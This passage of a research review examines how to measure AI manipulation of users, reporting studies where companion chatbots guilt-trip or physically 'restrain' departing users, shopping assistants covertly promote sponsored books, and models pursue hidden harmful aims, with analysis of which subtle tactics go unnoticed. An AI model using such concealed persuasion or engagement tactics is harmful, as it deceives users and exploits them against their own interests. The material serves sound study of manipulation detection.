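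The judgment "it tried to manipulate me" is partly a conclusion people draw from information, so researchers should report it separately from feelings. Dillard and Shen's threat scale includes this judgment as one of its four items ("The message tried to manipulate me"), so a disclosure could raise the threat score even if the conversation felt no different.

### When a companion won't say goodbye

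AI companions are chatbots that companies sell as friends, partners or confidants. Many of these companies earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave.

They first audited six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers coded the companion's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion named Flourish, used none. In some replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt it by going. In others, it demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, described physically holding the user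 back, or ignored the goodbye.

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a two-line exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

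| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100, separate sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: Jessie grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
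| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five emotional replies kept people chatting significantly longer than the neutral goodbye. But some of the difference may have little to do with manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while "one more thing" gave people a reason to wait. A sincere reminder about a dentist's appointment would presumably have kept people too. The experiment had no honest-persuasion arm with a reply like that, which would have helped to separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

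After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. For each feeling, they rated three items, such as "I felt guilt about trying to end the conversation", on a 100-point scale. The alphas ranged from .93 to .98. De Freitas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement.

Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". With "I need you", curiosity had the opposite effect, and the researchers suspect that the neediness put people off.

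Another experiment with 1,160 people compared "one more thing" with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The length of the chat made no difference. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after "one more thing" and 50 to 52 after the neutral goodbye, while enjoyment was the same in both groups.

However, curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of the extra time. In the main experiment, the same message kept people about 82 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye. If the total effect was similar here, rated curiosity explains less than a tenth of it. People also rated their curiosity after they had stayed or left, so someone who had chatted for three more minutes may have inferred from this that she was curious.

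Politeness could explain some of the rest. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once more, 50 for each tactic. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Even when Jessie had said "I need you", 54% of people replied politely and 21% reacted negatively. One participant reassured Jessie with "You have been more than enough". None of the rating scales measured whether people felt obliged to be polite, so the researchers couldn't count this as a reason for staying.

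The result for guilt may not carry over to real companions either. De Freitas and colleagues hadn't expected much guilt after 15 minutes with a stranger. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom shared excerpts from their chats. Some companions begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A sample of 16 can't show how common this is, but guilt could plausibly keep someone in a relationship like that.

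### Did "one more thing" feel manipulative?

People who read the two-line exchanges rated all five tactics as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, including the most effective one, which plays on the fear of missing out. These published ratings support a weaker claim than the one De Freitas made in an interview with Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, where he said that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation through that fear.

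"One more thing" avoided a backlash. It didn't significantly increase people's intention to quit the app, their intention to warn others, or their belief that the company was liable or deserved to be sued. (The last two ratings had a combined alpha of only .28, so the researchers analysed them separately.) "You're leaving already?" raised only the liability rating. The restraint message and "I need you" raised all four.

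The comparison may slightly understate the backlash, because the neutral reply in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now". A bigger problem is that the people who rated the messages as manipulative were reading someone else's conversation. The researchers didn't ask the people who had stayed with Jessie whether she had manipulated them. Only 4% of the coded replies to "one more thing" were negative, which suggests that few people resented it at the time. In a 2026 talk abstract, also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less inclined to stay out of curiosity. If so, the people the tactic keeps in the conversation would tend to be those who rate it as less manipulative.

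### Pleasant influence gets low scores

Felt-pressure ratings work best on clumsy tactics, such as a companion grabbing its user's arm. They work much less well on tactics that people enjoy or don't notice, such as flattery. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used ten scripted manipulations. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative. They flagged 4% of flattering messages and followed the accompanying suggestion 77% of the time. The low flag rate suggests that the flattery rarely bothered them, but the study can't show how many people it swayed, because no version made the same suggestions without flattery.

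Selective omission is even harder to feel. When a chatbot describes a rival book in one flat sentence, the shopper has nothing to resist. A friendly, well-informed case for one side can also move people without annoying them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who got no disclosure, while their ratings of manipulation averaged about 2.6 out of 7. People have even given favourable ratings to a chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories to them.

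Unpleasantness isn't a reliable sign that influence has worked. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less belief change. But in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of 360 participants, people gave marginally more to charity after talking with pessimistic chatbots, even though they found them less trustworthy and less competent. A developer who judged a model safe because people felt little pressure could therefore end up with one that manipulates them in ways they find pleasant. De Freitas and colleagues worry that companies have an incentive to do this, because subtle tactics keep users without alienating them.

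### Honest pressure

Suppose a man describes chest pain to a chatbot, and it tells him to stop typing and call an ambulance. He could reasonably agree that the message tried to pressure him and to make a decision for him. Those answers would give the conversation a high threat score, even though it may have saved his life.

Ordinary health messages raise these scores too. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, readers gave AI-written anti-smoking messages an average of 2.18 for threat to freedom, which is 30% of the way from 1 to 5. The covert policy chatbot's score of 2.6 for manipulation is 27% of the way from 1 to 7. The comparison is rough because the items and participants were different, but these two scores alone give no reason to suspect that the chatbot was the one with a hidden aim.

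Initial disagreement with the policy also raises the ratings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that someone completely opposed to the policy at the start would score about 0.8 points higher on the seven-point anger scale than someone completely in favour, and about 2 points higher on a scale of how much people argued back in their heads. A fair comparison of two chatbots therefore requires assigning people to them at random.

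An honest-persuasion arm deals with much of the problem. Asking people why refusing would have been hard also helps. The man with chest pain and the intimidated patient in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example could agree equally strongly that someone had pressured them, but they would give different reasons. He would say that he might be having a heart attack. She would say that she didn't want to upset the doctor, which has nothing to do with her health.

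### During the conversation or afterwards

People's reports of manipulation can depend on when they are asked. Poonsiriwong and colleagues let participants flag messages throughout the conversation, and 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Afterwards, participants rated how present manipulative patterns had been, from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present), and the group averages ranged from 3.1 to 3.6.

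The later ratings may include doubts that seemed too vague to justify a click, or that people didn't want to interrupt their task to report. Being asked may also have made people think there was something to find. Every participant had encountered the scripted manipulations, so there is no way to tell how people would have rated a conversation without them.

Feelings can also change once people learn more. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), some users of a chatbot that slipped advertisements into its answers felt angry and tricked after they noticed the disclosure. Their anger doesn't show that the conversation had felt like pressure. *Deceptive, Disruptive, No Big Deal* (2024), a study of Japanese users and manipulative websites, separated the comments people made while first using a site from those they made after learning what the study was about. Chatbot researchers could do the same by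 asking people to rate pressure before and after the debrief.

Researchers can also check people's typed messages for signs of pressure without interrupting them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched participants' messages for phrases such as "not convinced" and "I doubt". The 10% who used at least one of these phrases later scored higher for arguing back in their heads (4.58 out of 7, compared with 3.61 for everyone else), but they were only slightly angrier. The phrases are therefore a better sign of disagreement than of felt pressure, and most people who argued silently showed no sign of it in the chat.

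## Whether people notice that they are being influenced

Ratings of pressure miss influence that people enjoy, so researchers also ask people whether they noticed being influenced. The answers matter most under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence. But influence can be hidden in several ways. A shopper may notice that a chatbot is pushing certain books and still wrongly think that it had no effect on her.

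### Four things a target can be aware of

| What the target may know | Sample question or task | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| That the AI tried to influence her | "Did the assistant favour any of the options?" | Compare the rate of "yes" answers with a neutral arm |
| What the aim was | "Which of these books was it promoting?" | Compare with the model's instructions |
| That the conversation changed her answer | "Would you have answered differently without the assistant?" | Compare with her answer before the conversation, and with changes in a neutral arm |
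| How far it changed her answer | "What rating would you have given without the assistant?" | Compare the average estimate with the difference in belief shift between the arms |

A person can have any of these kinds of awareness without the others, except that someone who identifies the aim has normally noticed the attempt. For instance, someone may know that she has changed her mind about a tax but believe that the chatbot she discussed it with was impartial.

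In an experiment, researchers know the right answers to questions about the AI's behaviour because they wrote its instructions. Participants' answers about how much the AI influenced them are harder to check, because nobody can observe what a person would have thought without the conversation. Suppose beliefs shift by 11 points more in the hidden-aim arm than in the neutral arm. If people in the hidden-aim arm estimate on average that the assistant moved them by 4 points, they have probably missed most of its influence. Researchers should ask the neutral arm the same question, because people may also think a neutral assistant moved them by a few points.

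### Detection in the eBook experiment

After choosing a book, participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues answered the question "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" Search users answered the same question about the search interface. Those who said yes then saw a list of all the books recommended in their session and ticked the ones the assistant had seemed biased towards. The researchers defined detection accuracy as the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and gave a score of zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

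A group's average is roughly the share of people who noticed bias multiplied by the accuracy of their ticks. For the chatbot given plain instructions to persuade, that is 0.223 × 0.801, or about 17.9%.

| How the shopper found a book | Noticed bias | Accuracy of ticks among those who noticed | Detection accuracy | Extra sponsored choices compared with the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | – |
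| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | – |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 34 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 29 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 14 points |

Few people noticed the persuasion, but most of those who did could tell which books the chatbot was promoting. The measure of how well they could tell is lenient, because someone who ticked one sponsored book and missed three others would score 100%.

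The word "bias" in the question may also have led some people to say no even though they knew about the promotion. About 60% of the labelled group reported no bias, despite the warning and the "Sponsored" labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Others may have thought that promotion wasn't bias if the shop was open about it. If so, some people in the unlabelled groups may also have recognised a sales pitch but still reported no bias.

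### How many people were swayed without noticing

Salvi and colleagues conclude that there is "a wide zone of undetected manipulation", because people gave in to the persuasion far more often than they detected it. However, about 27% of shoppers would have chosen a sponsored book even with the neutral chatbot, so the fair comparison is between the share of people who noticed and the increase in sponsored choices above that 27%.

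Given plain instructions to persuade, the chatbot changed the choices of at least 34% of shoppers, and 22% noticed bias. The data don't show which individuals the chatbot swayed, so the share who were swayed but reported no bias could be anywhere from 12%, if it swayed everyone who noticed, to 34% or more, if it swayed none of them.

The concealing chatbot changed the choices of about 14% of shoppers, and 15% noticed bias. Based on these figures alone, it is possible that everyone it swayed noticed the bias, though that would be very surprising.

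In the study by Salvi and colleagues, concealment reduced a chatbot's influence and people's ability to detect it by about the same proportion. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the persuasive chatbot that didn't conceal its persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 points and detection accuracy by 14 points. With concealment, those increases were 14 and 6 points, both about 60% smaller. Salvi and colleagues say that concealment made the persuasion nearly invisible, but relative to its influence, the concealing chatbot was about as easy to detect as the other persuasive chatbot.

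### Hits and false alarms

Some people will say they noticed bias whatever the chatbot did. Psychologists who study detection therefore separate hits, which are reports of influence when there was an attempt, from false alarms, which are reports of influence when there wasn't. A study can measure the false-alarm rate only if it includes a neutral arm, in which the chatbot doesn't try to influence people.

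A simple correction assumes that some share of people, p, really notice the attempt, and that everyone else says yes at the false-alarm rate:

hit rate = p + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

p = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The neutral chatbot's 10.7% rate of "yes" answers can serve as the false-alarm rate. For the chatbot with plain instructions to persuade, p is (0.223 − 0.107) / (1 − 0.107), or 13%. For the concealing chatbot, p is 4%, and the difference between its rate of "yes" answers and the neutral chatbot's isn't statistically significant.

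These estimates are probably too low. The neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first, so a few of its users may have noticed real bias. The correction also assumes that habitually suspicious people are no better at detecting promotion when it is actually there. But the people who noticed bias in the concealing chatbot ticked sponsored books 68% of the time, compared with 38% for the neutral chatbot, so some of them had evidently detected the promotion. The follow-up task revealed awareness that the yes-or-no question was too crude to detect, which is a good reason to ask people what the aim was as well as whether there was one.

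Without a neutral arm, a leading question can make people look very perceptive. Suppose researchers ask "Did the assistant try to manipulate you?" and 50% of people in the hidden-aim arm say yes. If 48% say yes in the neutral arm, p, the estimated share who noticed the manipulation, is only about 4%. Researchers can avoid suggesting the idea by counting the suspicions that people voice unprompted, as Sahand Sabour's team did, but this misses people who noticed and saw no reason to mention it.

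### Comparing people's reports with their own changes

If people give an answer before they encounter the AI, researchers can compare each person's report of being influenced with how much their answers changed. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, did this with 278 people who imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after seeing its description. They then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, rated the product again, read the other source and gave a final rating. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make a positive and a negative version for each product.

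The researchers measured a source's influence as the change in people's ratings immediately after they read it, counting movement in the source's direction as positive. They also asked people to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been.

People ranked the summary as more influential than the reviews in 15.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues report that the summary actually had the larger influence in about 27 to 28% of cases, nearly twice as often. Their other figures suggest a wider gap. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more. Adding the cases in which people correctly ranked the summary higher would bring the total to about 38%, if all the percentages refer to the same set of cases.

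The ranking matched the more influential source about two thirds of the time. Someone who always ranked the reviews first would have done about as well, with 61% to 73% of cases right, depending on which total is correct. People did have some insight, since they tended to give a source a better rank when it had moved them more, but the correlations were modest (0.22 to 0.25 in size).

A bigger problem is that being helpful is different from being influential. A shopper might think that a damning summary is vague and poorly supported, and still decide that the camera isn't worth the risk. She could call the summary unhelpful and admit that it changed her mind without contradicting herself. Wang and colleagues describe their result as "unrecognized reliance", but to establish that, they would have needed to ask people which source changed their rating more. This part of their analysis was also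 exploratory, meaning they hadn't planned it in advance.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) did ask about influence in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, and found people more aware of it. They had 240 American investors rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, but presented it as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it connected the arguments to facts about them, such as their job, income, household and values. It used the same evidence for both halves.

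Of the people who heard personalised arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also felt more influenced, averaging 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.46. Yet the two groups' opinions of the AI were not detectably different on any of seven measures, including how trustworthy, intelligent and correct it seemed. An evaluator would therefore have found the influence by asking about it directly, but not by asking only about trust.

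Participants may have recognized the AI's influence easily because they rated it just after deciding whether to change their ranking, and many could have relied on remembering what they did. Knowing why they did it is harder, and people's explanations of their own changes of mind are often unreliable.

The ratings were also a poor guide to how much people were influenced. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, with a correlation of 0.40. This is partly automatic, since anyone who already agreed with the AI had no room to move closer. But the correlation between starting distance and how influenced people felt was only 0.12, too small for the study to distinguish from zero. Those who already agreed may have been reporting a gain in confidence, which tended to be larger for them.

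Repeated judgements can show how strongly an AI influences each individual. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. After each judgement, they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Researchers could ask participants to estimate how often they had changed their answers, then compare each estimate with that person's record. The interaction also gradually made participants' own judgements more biased, which is presumably much harder to notice than a decision to change an answer.

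### Influence inside ordinary tasks

People have less reason to look for persuasion when they are using AI for something else. In *GenAI Advertising* (also titled *Ads that Talk Back*), Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that included advertisements in its answers. It inferred a person's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, then picked a relevant product to mention. Someone who asked for help planning a trip, for example, could get an itinerary built around an advertiser. The researchers randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a disclosure.

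Even with the disclosure, 49% of people noticed no advertisements. Participants often noticed that the chatbot mentioned products but didn't think of this as advertising, so a question like "Did it mention any brands?" would have made them look more aware than they were. Very few people clicked on the disclosure for details, and several asked the chatbot about the advertisements.

People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. But a person who overlooks an advertisement may not be affected by it, so the 49% is not an estimate of how many people the advertisements swayed.

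In two experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved closer to the AI's position, although most of them were unaware that the suggestions were biased. The 2024 version of the paper was titled *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, and it appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

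Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had found the same kind of shift in an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. In the later work, the assistant also had more influence than similar suggestions shown as static text. One plausible reason is that people come to regard a suggestion as their own opinion once they have accepted it into their essay. If so, asking them what the AI was trying to make them think may not reveal much.

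### Why awareness needs a measured effect beside it

A low rate of awareness may mean that a chatbot hid its attempt at influence well, or that it didn't make one. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because people notice both clumsy manipulation and open, honest argument. Neither rate is good or bad in itself, and how to interpret it depends on whether the AI changed people's beliefs or choices.

| | Beliefs or choices differ from the neutral arm | No measurable difference |
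|---|---|---|
| **Reports of influence are close to the neutral arm's** | Influence that people didn't notice | No attempt, or a hidden one that failed |
| **Reports of influence are well above the neutral arm's** | Influence that people noticed, such as a guilt trip or honest advocacy | An attempt that people saw and rejected |

Treating low awareness as a sign of safety would reward developers for hiding manipulation better, while treating high awareness as a sign of safety would give a good score to a companion chatbot that openly begged its users to stay. It is better to report awareness and influence together. If fewer people notice bias in a new version of a shopping chatbot, that is good news if the chatbot also influences them less, but bad news if its influence is unchanged.

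Unnoticed influence is not necessarily manipulation. A tutor with no hidden aim can explain compound interest so well that many people change their minds about saving, and most of them will correctly report that the tutor did not try to influence them.

### Noticing influence without resisting it

Several results cast doubt on whether noticing influence protects people from it. In the book experiment, the warning and labels made more people notice bias but didn't significantly reduce how often they chose sponsored books. The investors studied by Rahman and colleagues clearly noticed that the AI had tailored its arguments to them, but they still changed their rankings more often. In the writing-assistant experiments, warnings before or after the task also failed to protect people. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias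 is known*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

A warning after the task is hard to act on, because to undo the influence, people would have to know how much the AI had changed their views, not only that it had tried to. Someone who learns that her writing assistant was biased against the death penalty has to guess what she would have thought without it. She could easily correct too little, or not at all if she believes she ignored the suggestions.

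People may also notice influence and see no reason to resist it. An investor with a low income could reasonably think her income affects how much risk she should take, and be glad that the AI brought it up. Rahman and colleagues chose three companies that people could defend ranking in any order, so changing a ranking wasn't a mistake. Their results show that people can recognise influence and still go along with it, but not that people tried to resist and failed.

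It is hard to measure how much noticing the bias protects shoppers. Comparing those who noticed it with those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a shopper who dislikes thrillers is more likely to become suspicious when a chatbot keeps praising one, and would have turned it down anyway.

A label provides a better comparison, but if most people ignore the label, its overall effect understates how much noticing helps. In the book experiment, the warning and labels raised the share of people who noticed bias by 17.6 percentage points and reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points. If they reduced those choices only by making more people notice, then noticing lowered the chance of a sponsored choice by about 32 percentage points (5.7 / 17.6) among the people who noticed because of them. That would cancel nearly all of the chatbot's influence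 on those people.

This estimate is very uncertain, because the data are also compatible with no protection and the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. The labels may also have put off some people who wouldn't have called the recommendations biased. Still, the small overall effect of the labels is only weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't protect people, because most of the people who saw the labels reported no bias.

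## What people do and say once the influence is disclosed

People who don't notice an influence during a conversation can still judge it afterwards if someone explains how it worked. Researchers have to explain it in the debrief anyway, so they can then repeat their earlier questions and see whose answers change.

### The regret test

The test builds on Allen Wood's idea that manipulation disrupts ways of choosing that people would endorse if they saw the matter clearly. If a shopper no longer wants a novel after learning that the shop told its chatbot to promote it, her choice depended on not knowing this, which is a reason to suspect the influence. Honest teaching should pass the test, because someone who has learned how compound interest works has no reason to doubt it when she finds out how her tutor planned the lesson.

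Disclosure can make people suspicious of influence that was not manipulative. Suppose a voter changes her mind about a tax after reading an accurate fact sheet, then learns that a party she dislikes wrote it. She may change her mind back. Researchers therefore need to tell people how the influence worked as well as who was behind it, and to ask those who change their minds back why they did.

Some answers would also have changed without any manipulation, for instance because a debrief makes people warier. Subtracting the change in a comparison arm helps to remove this:

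regret = change after the debrief in the manipulated arm − change after the debrief in the comparison arm

If the measure is the share of people who stand by a choice, a negative result means more people in the manipulated arm withdrew from it.

### Keeping the book or taking the dollar

In the eBook experiment, Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book both before and after a debrief that revealed which titles were sponsored. The researchers had predicted that people would stick to their first decision. Most did, but in every group more people switched from the book to the dollar than from the dollar to the book.

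| How the shopper found a book | Kept the book before the debrief | Kept it after | Change in points | Switched to the dollar | Switched to the book | Share of keepers who switched to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 | 10 | 5 | 7.5% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 | 14 | 1 | 11.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 | 26 | 5 | 17.1% |
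| The same, with a warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 | 23 | 3 | 14.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 | 24 | 3 | 15.6% |

For the chatbot with plain instructions to persuade, the result depends heavily on the comparison arm:

- Compared with the search page: −5.2 − (−1.2) = −4.0 points
- Compared with the neutral chatbot: −5.2 − (−3.2) = −2.0 points
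- Compared with the labelled chatbot: −5.2 − (−5.0) = −0.2 points

The comparison with search shows how much regret came from the chatbot and its persuasion together. The comparison with the neutral chatbot isolates the effect of the persuasion, and the comparison with the labelled chatbot isolates the effect of leaving out the warning and labels.

The neutral chatbot is a better comparison than the search page for measuring manipulation, since people may distrust a choice simply because an AI was involved. But the 95% interval for that comparison, calculated from the numbers who switched, runs from about −5 to +1 points, so the experiment can't show that persuasion caused any regret. Pooling all three persuading chatbots gives −1.9 points, with an interval that still just includes zero. To detect a 2-point difference reliably, a study would need a little over 2,000 people in each group,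 about five times as many as this one had.

The changes in points also look small partly because most people had already taken the dollar the first time, so they had no book to give up. Of the 152 people who had kept a book that the persuading chatbot helped them choose, 26 gave it up, or about one in six, compared with about one in nine for the neutral chatbot. These shares better reflect how common regret was among people who could show it. They are less reliable for comparing the groups, because people chose whether to keep the book, and those who kept it may differ from group to group.

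The debrief also gave little cause for regret to keepers who had resisted the chatbot and picked an unsponsored book. If only people with sponsored books switched to the dollar, and people had kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate, then about 93 of the 152 keepers had a sponsored book, and 28% of those 93 gave it up. The same calculation gives about 43% for the neutral chatbot and 34% for the search page.

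If those assumptions are roughly right, persuasion produced more regret in total because it led more people to choose sponsored books, not because it made the owner of a sponsored book more likely to regret it. Reporting the switches separately for sponsored and unsponsored books would show whether this happened.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created genuine conviction, since most keepers stood by their choice. A pilot result gives this some support. Nearly everyone took the cash when the offer was $2, so most keepers probably valued their book at between one and two dollars, and a fairly small loss of enthusiasm would have made them switch. But they were answering the same question for the second time in a few minutes, and some may have repeated their answer because they like to be consistent, as many people do. Asking participants for the smallest sum they would accept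 in place of the book, before and after the debrief, would detect smaller changes and would include the people who took the dollar the first time.

### Why labelled shoppers changed their minds too

The share of people keeping their book fell by 5.0 points in the group that saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, almost exactly as much as in the groups that saw neither. But the regret test seems to predict that the group that saw them would have less to regret, because they knew about the promotion from the start.

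Many of these shoppers may still have learned something new from the debrief. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers may not have connected the labels with the chatbot's advice. A shopper could also have understood the label but not guessed that the chatbot was deliberately giving the other books flat descriptions.

But the debrief itself may have caused some of the drop. It presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, and people who have just read that an AI manipulated them may think keeping the book would look foolish. The results for the neutral chatbot give this explanation some support. That chatbot listed sponsored books first but didn't argue for them, yet the share of its users keeping their book fell by 3.2 points. Search users, whose page also put sponsored books near the top, barely changed their decisions. They hadn't talked to an AI, so a debrief about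 AI manipulation gave them less reason to doubt their choice.

The two explanations make different predictions about the labelled shoppers who had already noticed the bias. If new information caused the drop, these shoppers should have switched less often than those who had noticed nothing. If the wording of the debrief caused it, both groups should have switched about equally often. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who notice bias differ in other ways from people who don't.

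A better test would randomly vary the debrief. Half of the people in each arm could read a plain account of what their chatbot had done, and the other half could read the same account with the word "manipulation" in it. If the second version produced more regret even among users of the neutral chatbot, the difference would be due to the wording. (Researchers have other ways to correct for answers that a debrief induces, and these belong with demand effects.)

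Researchers can also disclose the influence in stages. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes interviews in which participants learned step by step about the hidden conversational strategies of a chatbot called Day. The researchers wanted to hear participants' original impressions before knowledge of the strategies could affect their memories. Researchers studying regret could likewise first tell participants that the chatbot had a hidden aim, then describe its methods, and finally correct any false claims. Asking about regret after each step would show which information changed participants' minds.

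### Disclosure during the conversation

Smith and colleagues tested what happens when people learn about manipulation while it is still happening. In an experiment on their warning interface, DISARM, 488 Americans chose one of several everyday topics and asked an AI model for advice on it. In every conversation, the model secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages.

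A random 238 of them used DISARM. After the model's third reply, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest reply. From then on, the interface put a tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be working, and the hidden aim it might serve. The labels came from the model's plans rather than from text coding.

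People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the model's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% smaller shift. The difference was 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 16.

The result is harder to interpret as regret because participants rated the belief before and after the conversation, but not when the first notice appeared. Some may have abandoned a view they had formed during the first three replies, while others may have resisted the replies that followed. A rating just before the notice would have distinguished these cases, although it would have interrupted the conversation.

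The experiment also never had DISARM flag an honest adviser. People who see repeated warnings might discount good advice as well, and participants could easily have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist. The results therefore show that the disclosures greatly reduced the model's influence, but not that they helped people tell manipulation from honest persuasion.

#### Trust fell more than the intention to act

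People who had seen the disclosures rated the model much lower than people who had not. On scales from 1 to 7, their ratings averaged 3.51 for its intentions, compared with 5.02, and 2.81 for how ethical it was, compared with 4.59. The disclosures had a smaller effect on people's plans. Agreement with "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" averaged 3.23 with the disclosures and 4.24 without them.

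The disclosures lowered ratings of intentions and ethics by about 0.85 standard deviations and the intention to act by 0.52. Smith and colleagues point out that someone may recognise an adviser as manipulative and still follow its advice. This can be reasonable, since a manipulative adviser may also make useful suggestions, and the item covers only "some" of the advice. Planning to follow a budgeting tip is very different from planning to make the risky investment that the model was pushing. A question about the specific action that served the hidden aim would have been more informative.

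After these ratings, the researchers told all participants that the model had deliberately used manipulative tactics and explained its aim. The participants then rated the advice again.

| Rating of the advice (1–7) | No live disclosure, before debrief | No live disclosure, after debrief | Live disclosure, before debrief | Live disclosure, after debrief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
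| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The regret formula can use the DISARM group as the comparison arm. That group had interacted with the same manipulative model, so the result shows how much further people's ratings fell when the debrief was news to them. For the accuracy of the advice, the difference is −0.98 − (−0.61), or about −0.4 points. For the intention to act, it is −0.61 − (−0.42), or about −0.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

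Learning about the manipulation afterwards also had less effect than learning about it during the conversation. Live disclosure lowered the intention to act by about 1.0 points, compared with 0.6 for the debrief alone. On the other four ratings, the debrief had about 60% to 85% of the effect of live disclosure. People may find advice harder to dismiss once they have accepted it. But the difference may not be due to timing, because DISARM users had also seen much more detailed evidence, with the manipulative phrases highlighted.

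The researchers did not ask for the belief rating again after the debrief, so the experiment can't show whether the 15-point shift lasted. They did ask how much the disclosure had changed people's opinion of the model or its information, and DISARM users and the others gave similar answers for different reasons. DISARM users more often said that the debrief had confirmed a suspicion, while the others more often described it as new information. A rating of how much people changed their minds would not have shown this difference on its own.

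People also became warier of AI assistants in general. Among those without DISARM, agreement that such assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 before the study to 4.52 after the debrief. This is another reason to include a comparison arm, because someone who has just lost trust in AI may also abandon sound advice.

#### What people typed

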